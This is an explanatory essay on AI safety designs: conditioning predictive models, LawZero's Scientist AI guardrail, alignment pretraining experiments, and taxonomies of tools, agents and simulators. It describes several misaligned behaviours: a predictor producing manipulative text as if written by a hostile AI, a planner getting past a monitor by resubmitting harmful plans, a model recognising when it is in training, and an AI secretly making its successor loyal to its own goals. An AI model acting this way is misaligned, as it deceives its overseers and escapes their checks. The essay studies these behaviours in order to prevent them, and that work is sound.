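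*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers how people could get useful work, such as alignment research, from a powerful model that only predicts. A user describes a situation in which someone would write the text she wants, and the model predicts that text. The paper's term for this is conditioning the model.

"Conditioning Predictive Models" compares a model's training data to the output of a camera. For a language model, the "camera" is everything between the world and the training text, including what people write, what they put online and what developers collect. A prompt acts like a report of what the camera has just recorded, and the model predicts what the camera will record next.

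When given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models wrote that there is no single solution. This was a sensible prediction, since an article with that title probably wouldn't contain one. When given the title of a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model announced a full solution and began to outline it. The new title changed the kind of document the model predicted, although the solution may have been worthless. The model had also been through post-training, which makes the result harder to interpret.

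A prompt can describe only what would be observed, not whether it is true. If a user adds a famous scientist's glowing review of a solution, the model predicts a world in which that review appears. In that world, the scientist may have checked the solution carefully, but someone may also have fooled her or forged the review.

The plan assumes the model is strictly a predictor, choosing each output because it is the best prediction and never for its effects. A model with hidden goals could also predict well until people asked for something important, then mislead them. Hubinger and colleagues think training on text is relatively unlikely to produce such a model, because prediction is a simple objective. They hope researchers could detect any that did arise by examining models' internal calculations.

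The assumption is much harder to defend for a post-trained model, because preferences seemed to bias such a model's predictions in Marks and colleagues' coin-flip experiment. This suggests that anyone following the plan should use a base model.

### When the likeliest author is an AI

Even a perfect predictor could be dangerous to use this way. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of asking for an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, the players would most likely have been exceptional people, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, the more impressive the research a user asks for, the more likely an AI would have written it. If that AI is misaligned, the model's prediction could be text designed to manipulate its readers.

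Suppose the model gives a probability $m$ that a misaligned superintelligence already exists, and assume that this AI would fake whatever the prompt describes. If people would otherwise produce such a text with probability $h$, the chance that the AI wrote it is

$$P(\text{AI}\mid\text{text})=\frac{m}{m+(1-m)h}.$$

With $m$ at one in 1,000, this gives:

| What the prompt describes | Chance that people would produce it | Chance that the misaligned AI wrote it |
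|---|---|---|
| A useful advance within a year | 1 in 10 | 1% |
| A major breakthrough within a year | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| A complete solution within a year | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

The user becomes less safe as she asks for more, even though the model hasn't changed. This matters even if the model isn't superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues point out that we shouldn't trust a human researcher who was doing his best to write what a hostile superintelligence would write. They assume, for planning purposes, that reading such text is always fatal. That is deliberately pessimistic, since a weak model would probably imitate a brilliant manipulator badly.

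In 2023, researchers had a GPT-3.5 model write an article about the future of AI, and the article ended with a line crediting "an AI writer". This is weak evidence of the problem, because post-training may have made the model more likely to mention AI. But models do learn from text that AI systems wrote, and the researchers expected the amount of such text to grow.

### Keeping the author human

One remedy is to write a prompt that describes a world in which advanced AI is unlikely. The prompt could report that a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. Hubinger and colleagues even consider a nuclear war after which the surviving safety researchers have many years to work without anyone building a powerful AI.

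This makes it less likely that someone builds a misaligned AI later, but it doesn't rule out one that already exists and has faked the evidence of the disaster. The disaster also makes the whole description less likely. If the disaster has a one in 100 chance of happening, and the survivors have a one in 10 chance of producing the research, then $h$ is one in 1,000, which puts the user back at 50%.

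Developers could lower $m$ by training only on older text, from before anyone could plausibly have built a superintelligence. The model would then have less data and know nothing about recent research. They could instead remove all AI-written text, in the hope that the model learns never to predict an AI author. But a single missed document would contradict that lesson, and a hostile AI could still influence the human-written text by persuading people what to write.

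A user could also divide a large project into many small requests, each of which people could plausibly fulfil. But if each request independently has a 1% chance of producing text from a misaligned AI, 100 requests have a 63% chance of producing at least one such text. The user also can't safely build up years of work by feeding each answer back in, because a year of research that appears overnight is even less likely to have a human author.

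Other remedies depend on solving part of the problem first. People could accept only proofs that a computer can check, but they don't know how to express most of what they want as a provable statement. They could describe a world in which every company builds AI by a safe method, but they would need to know roughly what that method is.

The remaining option is to limit the tasks given to the model. Hubinger and colleagues accept that conditioning can't safely produce anything beyond what some human society could conceivably do. They propose the plan for tasks at or slightly above human level, and expect that more capable systems will require other methods.

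### Explaining text instead of continuing it

Scientist AI would also be a predictor, but its designers want it to estimate what is true instead of what someone would write. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They worry that a model trained to imitate people will pick up human drives like self-preservation, and that reinforcement learning will then reward it for steering its users. In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI.

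The original design has two parts, a world model that generates possible explanations of the data and an inference machine that answers questions with probabilities. In July 2026, LawZero set out a more detailed version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues), which calls the corresponding parts the Explainer and the Predictor.

Before training, developers rewrite the data to separate claims from facts. If many websites repeat the myth that swallowed chewing gum stays in the stomach for seven years, Scientist AI's data would record only that each website said so. The claim itself would be a separate statement, and the Predictor would have to estimate the probability that it is true. If a hospital study found that gum passes through within days, the hypothesis that people are repeating a popular myth would explain both the websites and the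 study. The Predictor could then give a low probability to the claim and a high probability to finding it on the next website.

For a difficult question, the Explainer generates statements that might help answer it, and the Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, the Predictor's estimate for a mathematical conjecture might be uncertain, but a sketch of a proof could justify more confidence if each step looks right. The system can then show the sketch along with its answer.

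This should work best in subjects with many measurements and proofs. In politics or history, almost all the data would be claims, so the Predictor would have to apply what it learned elsewhere about the difference between claims and facts. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an assumption that still needs testing. They also list what the rewriting step must achieve but don't give a complete method.

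### Keeping consequences out of training

Bengio and colleagues rely mainly on what they call consequence-invariant training to keep the Predictor from becoming an agent. Developers train the Predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward it for what happens after people see its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes.

LawZero's rules also prevent a subtler mistake by requiring developers to choose between versions of an AI using only the original data. Suppose the newspaper that forecasts bank runs trains two versions of its AI on old records, and one gives a 10% chance of a run while the other gives 99%. If the newspaper published each version's forecasts for a few months and kept the more accurate version, it would keep the 99% one, because publishing that forecast causes bank runs. This would happen even though neither version was trained to cause them.

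The 2025 proposal also suggests restricting the system to counterfactual queries, much as a counterfactual oracle answers as if nobody will read its reply. In the 2026 version, the Predictor may estimate what would happen after each possible answer. In the newspaper example, it would output that 10% and 99% would each be accurate if printed. A separate program, called the scaffold, then chooses between them using rules that people have written and can inspect, which could include a rule to choose the calm week.

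This has an advantage over an oracle that chooses by expected score, because people can read the rule that decides which outcome to bring about. But the Predictor still needs evidence about both outcomes, and there may be little of it if the newspaper has always printed 99%.

### Checking what agents do

LawZero plans to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail on other companies' systems. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that an action by a system like Claude or Gemini causes harm, and block the action if the risk is too high.

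*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair a security weakness, interrupt an essential service or create another weakness. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the guardrail compares the probability of harm if the action goes ahead, $p$, with the probability if it doesn't, $p_0$. It blocks the action when

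$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}>\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is a threshold that people choose.

Suppose the threshold is 1 and the service has a 1% chance of failing without the patch. If the patch raises this to 2%, the left-hand side is about 0.70 and the guardrail allows it. If the patch raises it to 5%, the left-hand side is about 1.65 and the guardrail blocks it. The rule measures relative changes, so it would also block an action that raised a risk from one in a million to three in a million. Its owners would have to choose carefully which harms it checks.

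The guardrail also has to understand what the agent is doing. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. This is hard for a non-profit that began with about $30 million, because the largest companies keep improving their agents. Critics worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late to make a difference.

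Connecting the Predictor to a program that plans and acts also creates an agent, if we count the two as one system. That agent could exploit the Predictor's mistakes without anyone intending it to. Suppose the Predictor, used as a guardrail, wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. If the planning program keeps trying after each rejection and submits 50,000 harmful plans, about five will get through on average. Bengio and colleagues' safety argument doesn't cover agents built around the Predictor, or people who deliberately try to fool it.

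### Could training still produce a dangerous predictor?

Their argument is about whether the Predictor itself could become dangerous. It covers harms that require the guardrail to make many related mistakes, or very large ones. They prove that, under stated assumptions,

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Possible predictors are grouped by how well they score in training. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors that any group would have if training favoured none of its members. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share.

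Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the guardrail misses 30 separate warnings, and a randomly chosen predictor has an independent 50% chance of missing each. About one predictor in a billion would miss them all. If training could make such predictors at most 1,000 times more common, the chance of getting one would be no more than about one in a million.

The proof doesn't show that either number is small, so Bengio and colleagues argue for that separately. They say $R_{\text{shell}}$ should be tiny because few predictors would make the exact combination of mistakes required, and that $C_{\text{bad}}$ should be modest because nothing in training rewards a predictor for causing harm.

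The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that mistakes rarely happen together. Neural networks tend to treat similar questions in similar ways, which is why they can answer questions they have never seen. If all 30 warnings concern the same unfamiliar chemical, a single error about it could make the Predictor miss every one. Its chance of missing them all might then be close to 50% instead of one in a billion, even if it has no hidden goal.

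Training could also still produce a part of the network that pursues a hidden goal of its own while the Explainer gives reasonable explanations. Bengio and colleagues answer that such a goal would have to appear in the explanations or cause a coordinated pattern of errors, which would raise the training loss. They acknowledge that a network may hold beliefs it can't express in words, so inspecting the explanations wouldn't be enough to find them.

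Experiments at LawZero suggest why relying on good behaviour in training could be risky. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed one of several sentences, then asked the models which sentence it was. All the models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. With a few examples, they could also learn to distinguish added noise from dropout, a method that switches off parts of a network. Developers have used dropout during training, so a model might be able to use its effects to recognise when it is being trained. The experiments don't show that any model does this, or that it would behave differently if it did.

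LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Until then, the case for Scientist AI is mostly about a design. Its safety argument is more precise than earlier ones for oracles, but we can't tell from it whether a working Predictor would be accurate enough to be a useful guardrail.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

Under the third plan, developers accept that a language model will portray a character, and they try to improve that character before post-training. If models fill gaps in the assistant's character partly with what people say about AI, as nostalgebraist argued, developers could do this by adding text about well-behaved AI systems to the training data.

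Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the material about AI removed. Two more learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction. The synthetic documents showed AI systems misbehaving in difficult situations for one of these models, and behaving well for the other.

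They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions in thousands of short scenarios. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the questions. Tice and colleagues wrote no documents for the rest, to check whether the effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

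| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with related documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% is less surprising because there were on average about 2,800 documents for each of those questions in which an AI made the right choice in a similar situation. The fall from 40% to 6% on the other questions is better evidence that the model learned something general about AI assistants, though both sets of questions had the same two-choice format and came from writing about AI safety.

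Adding good examples also worked better than removing bad ones. The good documents often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it. A model trained on almost no text about AI has little information about what an assistant should do in that situation.

Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same post-training, using example conversations and then pairs of better and worse replies. This still left a large difference between two of the models. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on text about well-behaved AI.

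Surprisingly, after post-training, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to suppress in post-training if the model has already learned to recognise it. If that is right, more online stories about dangerous AI wouldn't necessarily make assistants more dangerous.

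Developers may not need to add the good documents early in training. Adding them only in the last 1% of base training gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, close to the 13.2% from including them throughout. Average scores on seven standard tests fell slightly, from 49% to between 45% and 47%. Some of that difference may be chance, because Tice and colleagues trained each version only once.

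This plan depends on later training preserving the character the model learned first. Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for finishing a task by any means. They also found that the good documents didn't protect models from emergent misalignment. Jose and Stastny's documents describing cheating as harmless didn't stop their model from becoming misaligned as it learned to cheat.

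Tice and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could test this directly. The models are too small for long tasks with tools, but researchers could train all four on arithmetic problems that a model can pass by cheating, like those in *Countdown-Code*. They could then check whether the model trained on text about well-behaved AI was slower to start cheating, and whether it still made good choices in other situations after the arithmetic training.

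## How well does the taxonomy sort real systems?

A safety plan that depends on a system's type is useful only if people can tell which type it is. The table below sorts eight systems by what their designers optimised them for and how much of the process a user specifies.

| System | Optimisation target | What the user supplies | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | Good routes, scored on things like distance and traffic | Two addresses and some settings | Tool | It does one task when someone opens it |
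| AlphaZero | Winning | The rules of a game | Agent | It chooses moves for their effect on the result |
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Matching shapes that scientists have measured | A protein's sequence | Two: tool and oracle | It has one task, which is to give true answers |
| GraphCast, the learned weather model | Matching past weather records | Recent weather | Two: simulator and tool | It runs the weather forward step by step, but does nothing else |
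| An image generator that turns noise into pictures | Recovering training pictures from noisy copies | A caption | None exactly | It aims at realism, but its steps clean up a picture and don't move a scene through time |
| YouTube's recommender | At first the next video watched, later the longer-term effects of recommendations | A viewing history | Two: tool and agent | Viewers use it to find videos, while training rewards it for its effects on them |
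| A base language model | Predicting text | The opening of a text | Simulator | It continues whatever process the opening suggests |
| A coding agent | Predicting text, then reward for finished work | A request, such as a bug to fix | Two: agent and genie | It picks commands for their effects, then waits for the next request |

Only Google Maps, AlphaZero and the base language model fit a single type cleanly. Of the other five systems, four fit two types and one fits none. The three clean fits are weak evidence for the taxonomy, because janus used Google Maps to illustrate tools and AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo, to illustrate agents, and introduced the simulator type to describe GPT.

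Some of these overlaps are harmless. We expect AlphaFold to wait for a protein sequence and return a predicted structure, whether we call it a tool or a narrow oracle. The coding agent's two labels matter more, because an agent may keep going after it finishes a command, whereas a genie stops. Janus classified Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, as a genie, but that model didn't spend hours running commands by itself.

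Process specification is also hard to assign to a whole system, because it depends partly on the request. A programmer can tell a coding agent to "make the tests pass", which specifies only a result. She can also tell the same agent to reproduce the bug and write a test that fails because of it before changing the code.

### Borderline simulators

Janus expected the edges of "simulator" to be fuzzy, and ended the essay with a table comparing GPT with various "quasi-simulators". It lists six properties, all of which GPT has:

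- It learns from data that supply their own correct answers.
- Its training pushes it towards the true probabilities in the data.
- It naturally runs forward through time.
- It is distinct from the things it simulates.
- It outputs probabilities.
- It treats its input as partial evidence about a situation and has to guess the rest.

BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, has five of these, since it doesn't naturally run a text forward. Conway's Game of Life has only two. Its rule runs forward and is distinct from the gliders it produces, but it doesn't imitate any data and calculates each step exactly from a complete grid.

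The only other entry with all six is the part of some reinforcement learning systems that predicts how the world will respond to an action. The rest of the system uses these predictions to plan, so one of the purest simulators in janus's table is a component of an agent.

Janus puts a question mark beside generative adversarial networks (GANs) because it is unclear whether their training leads to true probabilities. The generator is never given real pictures. It is trained only on whether a second network, the detector, classifies its pictures as real. If both networks could improve without limit, the generator's pictures should eventually match the real ones in every respect, including how often they show hands.

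A generator can do well by avoiding whatever it draws badly, as the one that hid its characters' hands did. Suppose half of all real drawings show hands, and the generator fools the detector 50% of the time when hands are hidden but only 10% of the time when they are visible. It succeeds 30% of the time if it shows hands as often as real artists do, and 50% of the time if it always hides them.

A model that learns by log loss can't gain this way. If it gave visible hands a 1% chance, its loss on that detail would be about 4.6 for every training picture that showed them, compared with 0.69 if it gave them the correct 50%. The detector can also adapt when the generator leaves out hands. In an equal mix of real and generated drawings, two thirds of those without hands are now fakes, so missing hands are evidence that a drawing is fake. This only helps if the detector learns the pattern.

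Janus suggests that a GAN trained on text might steer conversations away from subjects likely to reveal that it isn't human. Janus is willing to describe such a GAN as an agent that wants to play its roles accurately, but denies that GPT is one.

### Where does the system end?

A calculator is a tool, even inside a program that trades shares to make as much money as possible. The program pursues a goal, but the calculator still returns 12 for 7 + 5, whatever that does to profits. Because the program is an agent that contains a tool, we have to say whether we are classifying the whole program or the calculator.

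One forum writer used a similar example to explain why a base model can be part of an agent without being one. The writer considers a component tool-like if it has no preferences about the outside world that hold regardless of its input, and if a random sample of its behaviour has only a negligible chance of being a powerful optimiser that resists correction. The writer thinks most base models come close to meeting both conditions, while systems trained on rare or distant rewards don't. An idle rock also meets them, so the test can identify things without dangerous goals but can't show whether they are useful.

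The writer is right that putting a component into a larger system needn't change the component, but the larger system can still be dangerous.

The labels in the table also depend on what counts as part of each system. "AlphaZero" there means the network and the search that uses it, and "coding agent" includes the program that runs the model's commands.

### Four clues that can disagree

Suppose a bank uses a post-trained language model to answer customers' questions. The bank wants true answers, which suggests an oracle. The model's developers trained it first to predict text and then to earn high ratings, which suggests a mixture of simulator and agent. In conversation, it may behave like a clerk who would rather please a customer than admit he doesn't know. The bank deploys it to respond only when someone types a question, which suggests a tool.

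The bank can learn what the model can do today from its deployment, and how it handles ordinary questions from its behaviour. The training target is a better guide to which mistakes to look for, such as a confident wrong answer that customers like. The bank's intention is the weakest of these clues, because wanting an oracle doesn't make the model truthful.

Deployment can also change quickly. Janus noticed that GPT looked almost exactly like Bostrom's oracle when researchers used it through an online service. It ran only when given a question, returned only text and usually kept no memory afterwards. People chose to run it this way for good reasons, since GPT-3 often became incoherent over long texts and few people wanted to leave it unsupervised. As models became more reliable, companies gave them memory, tools and longer tasks. Anyone who had classified GPT as an oracle because of how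 it was deployed would have had to reclassify it.

### The farmer's donkey

Another problem with "tool" is that it describes a relationship. A 2025 post from the AI Safety Camp gives the example of a donkey, which is a tool to the farmer whose loads it carries but also has its own drives and may refuse to keep walking. Calling the donkey a tool describes its use to the farmer, but not what it will do when he isn't directing it.

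An AI system can be both a tool and an agent. A coding agent is a tool to the company that pays for it, even if it pursues goals while it works. Companies that call their AI products tools may be accurately describing how customers use them, but a product used as a tool can still have goals, as a farmer's donkey does.

The post also describes a trade-off between convenience and control. An investor using a spreadsheet enters every formula and can check every calculation. She could instead ask an AI assistant to maximise returns while managing risk. This is much less work, but the assistant would then decide what counts as an acceptable risk and which shares to sell.

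### Sorting by the shortest description

The AI Safety Camp post avoids some of these problems by sorting systems by what best compresses, or briefly summarises, their behaviour. For an agent, that is the consequences it brings about; for a tool, its affordances, or what a user can do with it; and for a simulator, the patterns of the system it models. For example, "it will probably win" is a good short description of AlphaZero, while "it continues the weather as past weather would have continued" suits GraphCast.

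The post defines an agent as something whose behaviour can be summarised by its consequences and which acts instrumentally, doing one thing as a means to another. Water meets only the first condition. We can summarise its complicated path by saying it ends up downhill, but it never does one thing as a means to another. People aren't pure agents under this definition either, because nobody can fully summarise human behaviour by its results. The post accepts this conclusion, which is odd because people are the usual model for an agent.

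This scheme handles mixtures better than janus's list does. The post distinguishes layered systems, such as a simulator that generates a character with goals, from entangled ones, in which simulating and choosing happen in one process. An economic forecaster would be entangled if it simulated several futures and selected the one that scored best on some measure. The post describes language models as partly layered and partly entangled, and attributes the entangled part to post-training.

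The best summary also depends on how much of a system's behaviour someone has seen. A model that fixes bugs all week looks like an agent whose goal is working code. If it then continues a detective story just as readily, "simulator" may summarise all of that behaviour better. Orseau and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared agent and device descriptions, because the result depended on which descriptions the observer allowed.

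### Sorting by how a system finds its answers

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge classifies systems by how they choose their outputs rather than by what they optimise for. A direct optimiser works out the best response to each new situation as it arises. An amortised optimiser learns from many examples which responses suit which situations, then applies what it learned. Training takes a lot of computation, but it is spread over many later answers that each take little.

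If $s$ is the situation, $a$ a possible response and $U$ a measure of how good the response is, a direct optimiser calculates

$$a^*=\arg\max_a U(s,a).$$

An amortised optimiser instead adjusts the numbers $\phi$ in a network $f_\phi$ to reduce its total error $\mathcal L$ on past situations $s_i$ and successful responses $a_i$:

$$\phi^*=\arg\min_\phi\sum_i \mathcal L\big(f_\phi(s_i),a_i\big).$$

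It then answers a new situation with $f_{\phi^*}(s)$, without searching for the best response.

A route app is a direct optimiser if it searches the map for each journey. An experienced taxi driver may be closer to an amortised optimiser, because he has learned from thousands of trips which road to take. If a bridge closes, the app finds a detour as soon as someone updates its map, while the driver may head for the bridge out of habit.

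This scheme puts Google Maps in the same group as AlphaZero's search, and a base language model in the same group as AlphaFold. It also separates two systems that janus would call agents, one that plans every action and one that repeats the kinds of action that were rewarded in training. These two can behave alike in familiar situations but very differently in new ones.

The scheme is most useful for predicting what more computing power will do. A chess program that searches can become extremely strong with only the rules and enough computing power, whereas an amortised player has to learn from perhaps millions of games. With unlimited computing power, the search program would find the best move, while the amortised player would only match its training data more exactly. Millidge concludes that a direct optimiser's safety depends almost entirely on its goal, while an amortised optimiser's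 safety also depends on the choice of training data. He expects amortised systems to be safer, partly because they are less likely to suddenly become much more capable.

Many systems combine both methods. AlphaGo's network learned which moves are promising, and its search explores them. A summary of the scheme, *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, therefore treats the two methods as ends of a spectrum. One commenter on the summary pointed out that a planner can consist entirely of learned parts, as in DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero. Another asked how the methods fundamentally differ, since a language model that always outputs the most likely word is also choosing a maximum. One answer is that a planner compares the consequences of its options, while the language model chooses the most likely word regardless of what it leads to.

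Coding agents are hard to place on this spectrum. The network produces each word by applying what it has learned, but over an hour it may write out a plan, run a test and try something else when the test fails. Millidge regards written reasoning as a basic form of direct optimisation. If he is right, the same model can be mostly amortised when producing one word but much more direct over a whole task. His reasons for expecting amortised systems to be safer would then apply less to the task.

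### Separating agency from autonomy

A short forum post proposes a simpler fix, after its writer realised that oracles and autonomous agents were easy to confuse. If an oracle can answer any question, someone can ask it many times a second how a car's steering wheel should turn next, and connect the answers to the wheel. The oracle would then be driving. The writer concluded that the important difference is whether a system acts only when someone asks it to, and that this is separate from whether it is an agent:

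| | Acts only when asked | Acts unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | An oracle that plans how to answer | A program that manages investments towards a goal |
| Not an agent | A calculator | A self-driving car, according to the post |

The grid shows that "tool AI" is ambiguous. The term could mean the whole bottom row or only the calculator's cell, and the writer had to look up the definition to find out which. The grid also helps with corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it. The writer suggests that for an oracle, this mostly means not trying to influence users through its answers. A system that acts without being asked also has to let people stop it.

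Neither axis is easy to apply. Drexler was willing to call self-driving cars agents, which would move them to the top row. A coding agent starts when someone makes a request, but it may then run hundreds of commands that nobody individually asked for. It falls in the left column if we count requests and in the right one if we count commands.

### Grading systems instead of sorting them

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replace yes-or-no categories with four scales from 0 to 5. Autonomy is how far a system can act without outside direction, and efficacy is how much it can affect its surroundings. Goal complexity covers things like breaking a goal into parts and balancing them, and generality is the range of tasks a system can do. They scored four systems:

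| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Of these systems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools is the closest to the coding agent, although it dates from 2024 and newer systems would probably score higher. It has the same autonomy score as AlphaGo but can affect far more than a board game, a difference that the word "agent" doesn't capture.

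Efficacy depends on the size of a system's effects and where they happen. A system that can make only limited changes in the physical world scores 3, the same as one that can make substantial changes by influencing people. The scale can therefore distinguish a program that recommends trades from one that carries them out, even if both use the same model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that adding tools, memory or reasoning can change a system's profile, and they suggest reassessing it for each deployment. Reassessment handles the boundary problem better than a permanent label on the model.

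The scores still require a lot of judgement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo a 1 for efficacy because the rules of Go limit what it can do. But they also credit it with complete mastery of that small world, and their grid would give a 3 to a system with comprehensive control of a simulated world. They describe the grid as a heuristic that needs refinement.

A bigger limitation is that the profile leaves out the training target. Suppose one model is trained to imitate careful stock traders and another is trained with rewards for profit. Both could have the same autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Those four properties might be enough for a regulator deciding how closely to monitor the models, but a researcher trying to predict which one would break the law for a large enough gain would also want to know how each was trained.

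### Why keep the simple types?

Four scales with six levels each allow 1,296 profiles, and few people could say offhand what precautions a system rated 3-3-4-3 needs. Arbital gives a good reason for using broader classes: they can correspond to different strategic situations. Some kinds of AI can do things that others can't, some can be built only in certain circumstances, and some are worth building only if particular assumptions hold. Someone choosing between research programmes needs to compare a few such possibilities before any of the systems exist.

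The best defence of the types, though, is that they describe the direction in which training pushes a system. Suppose two video services have recommenders with identical profiles. One learned to predict what viewers will choose, and the other learned from rewards for the hours viewers watch over the next month. Both suggest cooking videos to people who like cooking. If developers make each much more capable by continuing its original kind of training, the first should get better at predicting viewers' choices, while the second may get better at changing what viewers want. Calling the first a simulator and the second an agent describes this difference even while their recommendations are the same.

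Having several types also stops people from treating every capable system as an agent. Janus repeats a warning that this habit could be self-fulfilling, because people who can imagine only agents may build only agents. The types don't have to be exclusive to be useful in this way. As WillPetillo notes, real systems blend the properties of tools, agents and simulators, and the blend depends on how developers train them. A team could describe its coding agent as a simulator that was later rewarded for finished work and now runs with access to the company's servers. A safety reviewer would learn much more from that description than from the word "agent".
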